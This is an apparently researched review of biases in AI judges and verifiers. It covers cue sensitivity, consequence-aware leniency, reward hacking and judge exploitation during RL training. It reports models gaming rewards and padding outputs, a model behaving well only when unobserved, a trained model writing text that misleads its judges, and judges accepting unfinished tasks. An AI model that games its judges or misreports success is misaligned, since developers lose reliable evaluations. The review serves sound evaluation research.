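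An impartial judge bases its verdict only on the merits of the output, not on who wrote it, how it is presented, or what the verdict will lead to. *The Silent Judge* (2025) tests part of this standard by changing the stated author or date of a response. Current judges fail the test, and their explanations often omit the cue that changed their verdict.

### Partiality and lack of skill

A judge that decided by tossing a coin would be impartial, because it would treat every author alike, but it would be useless. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes error from bias. A judge that accepts "the square root of 36 is 7" because it misses the mistake has made an error, while a judge that accepts it because the answer cites an impressive textbook is biased.

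To measure bias alone, Zhou and colleagues start with pairs of answers that the judge has ranked correctly. They add a cue meant to make the judge prefer the worse answer, such as extra length or a confident tone, and count how many verdicts become wrong.

Skill still affects the result, because a cue is most likely to change the verdict when a judge sees little difference between the answers. Suppose a judge thinks answer A is 55% likely to be better, and a cue multiplies the odds for B by 1.5. The judge now favours B. If it had been 90% sure of A, the same cue would have left it 86% sure. A more skilled judge is less often unsure, so it can look more impartial even if it gives the cue just as much weight.

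### How much do irrelevant cues matter?

Many tests use methods described in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024). Researchers swap the order of two answers, add a fake citation, or tell the judge that most people prefer one answer. They then check whether the verdict changes.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, ran such tests on Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode on and off. The model kept the same verdict about 91% of the time with reasoning, compared with 85% without it. Reasoning also made it about 10 points more accurate, so part of the gain in consistency probably comes from fewer close calls.

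Another part of the improvement with reasoning is that verdicts become more stable in general. One of the cues was a random remark about an assistant's volunteer work at an animal shelter. Without reasoning, the model kept its verdict 89.2% of the time after this remark and 86.6% of the time after a false majority claim. With reasoning, it did so 93.8% and 91.8% of the time. In either mode, the majority claim lowered consistency by only 2 to 3 points more than the irrelevant remark did. Reasoning helped more clearly when the order of the answers changed, raising consistency from 83.4% to 91.3%.

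Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, reached a less favourable conclusion. A false majority cut DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 73% to 37% on one set of human preferences, and they conclude that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to this cue. But their detailed results mostly point the other way. The table shows the average loss of accuracy over four datasets of each kind, calculated from the published scores:

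| Judge | False majority, preference questions | False authority, factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.5 points | 22.0 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.5 points | 11.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.5 points | 13.8 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B distilled from R1 | 27.8 points | 19.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 7.3 points | 6.5 points |

R1 lost less accuracy than V3, the non-reasoning model from the same company, on all four preference datasets. The distilled Llama was less affected by majority opinion than ordinary Llama but more affected by authority. GPT-4o, which doesn't write long reasoning, was the most robust. Small differences mean little here because V3's accuracy on one dataset without any cue ranged from 54% to 70% between experiments.

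Wang and colleagues also report that reasoning models favour the last answer they read, but V3 did so much more than R1. V3's accuracy was 34.5 points higher when the better answer came last than when it came first, compared with 11 points for R1. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models treat the later answer as the result of further thought, and found that inserting "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the answers increased the preference for the later one. But when Zhou and colleagues tried this phrase, it overturned 34% of the correct verdicts of Qwen2.5-7B, a non-reasoning model, and only 11% of R1's.

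Across all twelve of Zhou and colleagues' cues, strong judges did about equally well with and without long reasoning. The last column subtracts the wrong verdicts that became right:

| Judge | Right verdicts that became wrong | Net loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.2% | 2.1 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.8% | 4.9 points |
| o4-mini | 12.3% | 4.5 points |
| Kimi-K2 (non-reasoning) | 12.4% | 2.2 points |
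| Qwen2.5-7B (non-reasoning) | 26.9% | 10.4 points |
| GPT-3.5 (non-reasoning) | 35.2% | 21.5 points |

The net loss is the better measure of bias because random changes in a judge's verdicts would go in both directions about equally often and cancel out. By this measure, Kimi-K2 did better than both R1 and o4-mini, although Zhou and colleagues conclude that reasoning protects against bias.

Judges can also favour a style of writing without any added cue. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a judge compared short stories by reasoning models with those by their non-reasoning counterparts. It preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs, while people preferred it 55.2% of the time. Sentence length explains at most part of the judge's preference, because the DeepSeek stories barely differed in sentence length and the judge still chose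 R1's in 19 of 20 pairs. Human readers disagreed too much to make it likely that every reasoning model's story was slightly better, which would lead a consistent judge to the same result.

### Does RL or reasoning explain the difference?

Reasoning while judging explains Jayarao and colleagues' result, because both modes use the same weights. Their experiment doesn't test the effect of how the model learned to reason. The comparison of R1 with V3 does involve RL, but V3 is a finished chat model, so the two also differ in other ways. The distilled Llama learned to reason by imitating R1 rather than through RL.

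Reward models, which judge without written reasoning, offer a comparison. Zhou and colleagues tested three reward models built from versions of Llama 3.1 8B, using the nine cues that apply to such models. The cues overturned 26.6% of correct verdicts for the reward model built from the base model, 23.3% for the one built from Llama's own chat version, and 25.0% for the one built from an RL-trained Tülu 3 checkpoint. Compared with the reward model built from the base model, the one built from the RL-trained checkpoint was more sensitive to a stated race (55% compared with 43%) and less sensitive to spurious detail (15% compared with 38%). These results show no sign of a general effect of RL, and the Tülu checkpoint had also been trained with SFT and DPO.

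RL can make a judge more impartial if the training data include misleading cues. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60% of training pairs. A judge rewarded for correct verdicts then gets more reward by picking the longer answer whenever it is less than 60% sure on the merits. If the longer answer is better only half the time, picking it for its length gains nothing. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) uses RL in this way, and Zhou and colleagues report that RL on pairs with added cues reduced bias with little loss of general accuracy. The cues need to appear on good answers too, or the judge may learn, for example, to mark down long answers.

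### When the verdict has consequences

A safety judge may know that a low score will lead a developer to retrain or withdraw the model it is judging. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested whether knowing the consequences changes a judge's labels. Three judges labelled the same 1,520 responses safe or unsafe, first with a neutral prompt and then with an added sentence about consequences. The sentence said that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent removal, or that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users.

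A judge distilled from DeepSeek-R1 changed the most. On subtly harmful responses to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the share it called unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3% when its prompt mentioned deployment. A cautious judge would have become stricter, since a mistake matters more when millions of people will use the model.

The average effect was much smaller. Gupta and colleagues report 2.2 to 3.5 points, depending on the judge and the sentence, but averaging their detailed results over both safety benchmarks gives 0.3 to 2.6 points. The share of responses that judges called unsafe fell by 2.7 points on HarmBench and 0.5 points on WildGuard. Some of this leniency was an improvement, because the judges also wrongly called fewer safe responses unsafe.

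The experiment had no control sentence of similar length that left out the consequences, so any added text about a safety evaluation might have had the same effect. The experiment also can't show that RL was responsible, because all three judges became more lenient on average, including the distilled one.

Gupta and colleagues searched the distilled judge's reasoning in 4,560 judgments for words that would show it had considered the consequences, and found none. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning can't reveal this bias. But their list included ordinary words such as "production" and "consequence", which should appear occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful requests, so the search may not have worked properly. Either way, a developer can avoid the problem by not telling the judge what its verdict will be used for.

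### Do models that exploit their rewards judge less honestly?

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the developer wanted, for example by making a test pass without fixing the program. A model that learns this in training may also become more likely to mislead people who rely on its verdicts.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) provides indirect evidence for this worry. Models began to misbehave on wider tests when they learned to exploit their rewards. Models that never learned to do so showed no such increase, so RL alone was not enough to cause the problem. Training prompts that presented the exploits as acceptable kept misbehaviour close to the level of models that had never learned any exploits.

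*Shallow Beliefs* also includes a simple test of judging. After training on documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, a model described its own exploits more favourably. But the documents caused this change, so the test doesn't show that learning to exploit a reward has the same effect.

According to *training a misaligned reward seeker*, a large model trained on exploitable tasks misbehaved to get reward but behaved well when nothing was clearly grading it. A judge like this might give honest verdicts in a routine test but be dishonestly lenient when leniency earned it a reward.

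A direct test would compare three checkpoints of one model: one from before RL, one that learned to exploit its rewards, and one that had the same amount of RL on tasks it couldn't exploit. All three would judge the same outputs, some containing exploits, once with a reward for approving them and once without. If only the second checkpoint became more lenient when approval was rewarded, reward hacking would be the likely cause.

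### What judge errors cost in training

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured the harm caused by a judge's errors in a setting where a program could calculate the true reward. A 4-billion-parameter model had to name the features, such as the user's role, that explained why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. The true reward penalised both missing and irrelevant features.

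One flawed verifier checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision. If three features matter and the model names those three and five others, this verifier gives full marks. The true score, which balances precision (3/8) against completeness (1), is about 0.55. The model learned to pad its explanations. In one run, the verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

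The next table compares several verifiers. The true score was 0.73 before training, and most rows average two runs:

| Verifier used in training | Score it gave late in training | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Language model (one run) | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Exact, but with one rule missing | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Checks only that the features are enough | 0.99 | 0.65 |

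The verifier with a missing rule gave scores that were far too low, but it did no harm because it still ranked explanations almost correctly. The verifier with random errors did about as much damage as the optimistic one, partly because a 15% error rate on each of ten features affects about 80% of explanations. But a developer would have seen from the noisy verifier's low scores that something was wrong, while the optimistic verifier's scores looked excellent.

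Optimistic verifiers did more than twice as much damage as pessimistic ones with the same amount of error in their rankings. The padding was harmful in all ten repeat runs with different software and models, but the harm was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original runs. Arunkumar and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters to answer medical, legal and financial questions, using various language models as verifiers to check each answer against a list of criteria. Three stronger models then graded the results. Using Gemma 4 26B as the verifier cost 98.8% less than grading with the stronger models, and the models trained with it scored on average 1 point lower than those trained with the best verifier tested.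 With an even cheaper verifier, the gap was 2.7 points on average and 6.2 points on one test. Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma after seeing the results, so a developer choosing a verifier in advance might do worse.

They also found that a weak verifier pushed the smallest trainee well below its starting score. Qwen3-8B did the same to a trainee that began as a copy of itself, although its verdicts matched the strong models' about as well as Gemma 4 26B's did. Both had an F1 of about 0.76 (F1 combines precision with the share of satisfied criteria that a verifier recognises, and 1 is perfect). The two verifiers evidently made different kinds of mistakes. Qwen may have failed partly because it favoured its own family's outputs, but Plesner and colleagues didn't test the cause.

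### Why both results can hold

Both studies use GRPO or a close variant, so only the relative rewards of answers to the same question matter. If a judge scores all four of a model's answers 0.15 too high, the error doesn't affect training. A judge that scores three of them perfectly but overrates the worst can distort training.

| Answer | True score | Advantage with true scores | Advantage with the lenient judge | Advantage with the fooled judge |
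|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −1.34 | −1.34 | +1.17 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −1.43 |
| C | 0.6 | +0.45 | +0.45 | −0.39 |
| D | 0.8 | +1.34 | +1.34 | +0.65 |

The lenient judge does no harm, even though it is wrong about every answer. The fooled judge is wrong only about A, but by giving it a score of 0.9, it gives the worst answer the largest boost. If answers like A make up 1% of the model's outputs at first, the fooled judge would be 99% accurate when tested on those outputs. As training makes such answers more common, its accuracy falls.

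A verifier that takes little compute can therefore work well if its mistakes rarely change the ranking and the model being trained doesn't find a kind of bad answer that the verifier overrates. Arunkumar and colleagues built verifiers with this weakness, and their language-model judge, which ranked explanations well, did no measurable harm. They recommend testing before training how a verifier ranks examples of likely exploits, such as padding.

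Judges in practical use tend to be too lenient. In *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of computer-use tasks, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one, or about two to one among the strongest judges. Every judge's most common mistake was to accept an unfinished task as complete. A model trained on such verdicts could learn to stop early and report success.

### Fooling the reference judge as well

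Plesner and colleagues' conclusion depends on the grades that strong models gave the trainees. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a test can go wrong. The researchers used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge, trained smaller Qwen3 judges to agree with it, and used those judges to train other models.

Models trained with judges that scored answers immediately eventually earned top scores from those judges but falling scores from the reference judge. Larger judges delayed this but didn't prevent it. When the judges reasoned before scoring, the reference judge's scores rose too, which looked like success.

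Liu and colleagues found that a trained Llama-3.1-8B had learned to write text that misled judges instead of answering the request. It did so in all of the roughly 100 outputs they checked. The same model beat its comparison model about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, close to the score of OpenAI's much stronger o3. So a judge from a different model family, using a different scoring method, didn't detect the problem.

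How well a judge agreed with the reference judge did not predict which of these outcomes would follow. Agreement here is a statistic on which 100 is perfect:

| Judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Marks its trainees got from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, immediate score with written criteria | 89.7 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation, then RL | 85.9 | Rose, through misleading outputs |
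| 4B, reasoning learned by RL alone | 85.1 | Fell |

RL played a small part in this. For judges first trained to copy the reference judge's reasoning, RL mainly improved formatting, cutting malformed outputs from 5–10% to under 1%. Models trained against RL-only judges also learned to exploit them, but their tricks didn't work on the reference judge. The judges trained by copying probably picked up the larger reference judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so the tricks that worked on these small judges also worked on it.

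The misleading strategy produced its big gains only after 700 to 1,000 training steps, so researchers could have missed it in a shorter run. Developers who train on a judge's verdicts need people to read a sample of the outputs throughout training, especially when scores suddenly rise.

### Which verdicts should a person check?

Developers can't have people check every verdict, so they may send only the uncertain ones. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 verdicts, 150 of them wrong, and a person checks those with a confidence below 0.9. The table compares a calibrated judge with one whose confidence is nearly always above 0.99:

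| | Calibrated judge | Overconfident judge |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts sent to a person | 300 | 20 |
| Errors among them | 105 | 7 |
| Errors left among the other verdicts | 45 of 700 (6.4%) | 143 of 980 (14.6%) |
| Accuracy after the person corrects the errors | 95.5% | 85.7% |

Both judges are equally accurate before the check, but the person corrects fifteen times as many errors with the calibrated one. A developer could easily miss this difference, because 35% of the verdicts sent for checking are wrong in both cases. The system would seem to select doubtful verdicts well with either judge, and the overconfident one would seem to need much less human time.

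Recalibrating the judge on labelled examples would help, but the developer can more simply send the 300 least confident verdicts for review, whatever their scores. If the overconfident judge still ranks its verdicts as well as the calibrated one does, the review exposes the same 105 errors. If its scores no longer give any indication of which verdicts are wrong, the review exposes only about 45, the same as a random selection would.

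Neither method finds errors that the judge makes with high confidence, which may include approving bad outputs that a trained model has learned to make look good. The developer should also check a random sample of the verdicts that weren't sent for review, since this can find errors however confident the judge is. A sample of 50 would contain about three errors from the calibrated judge and seven from the overconfident one.
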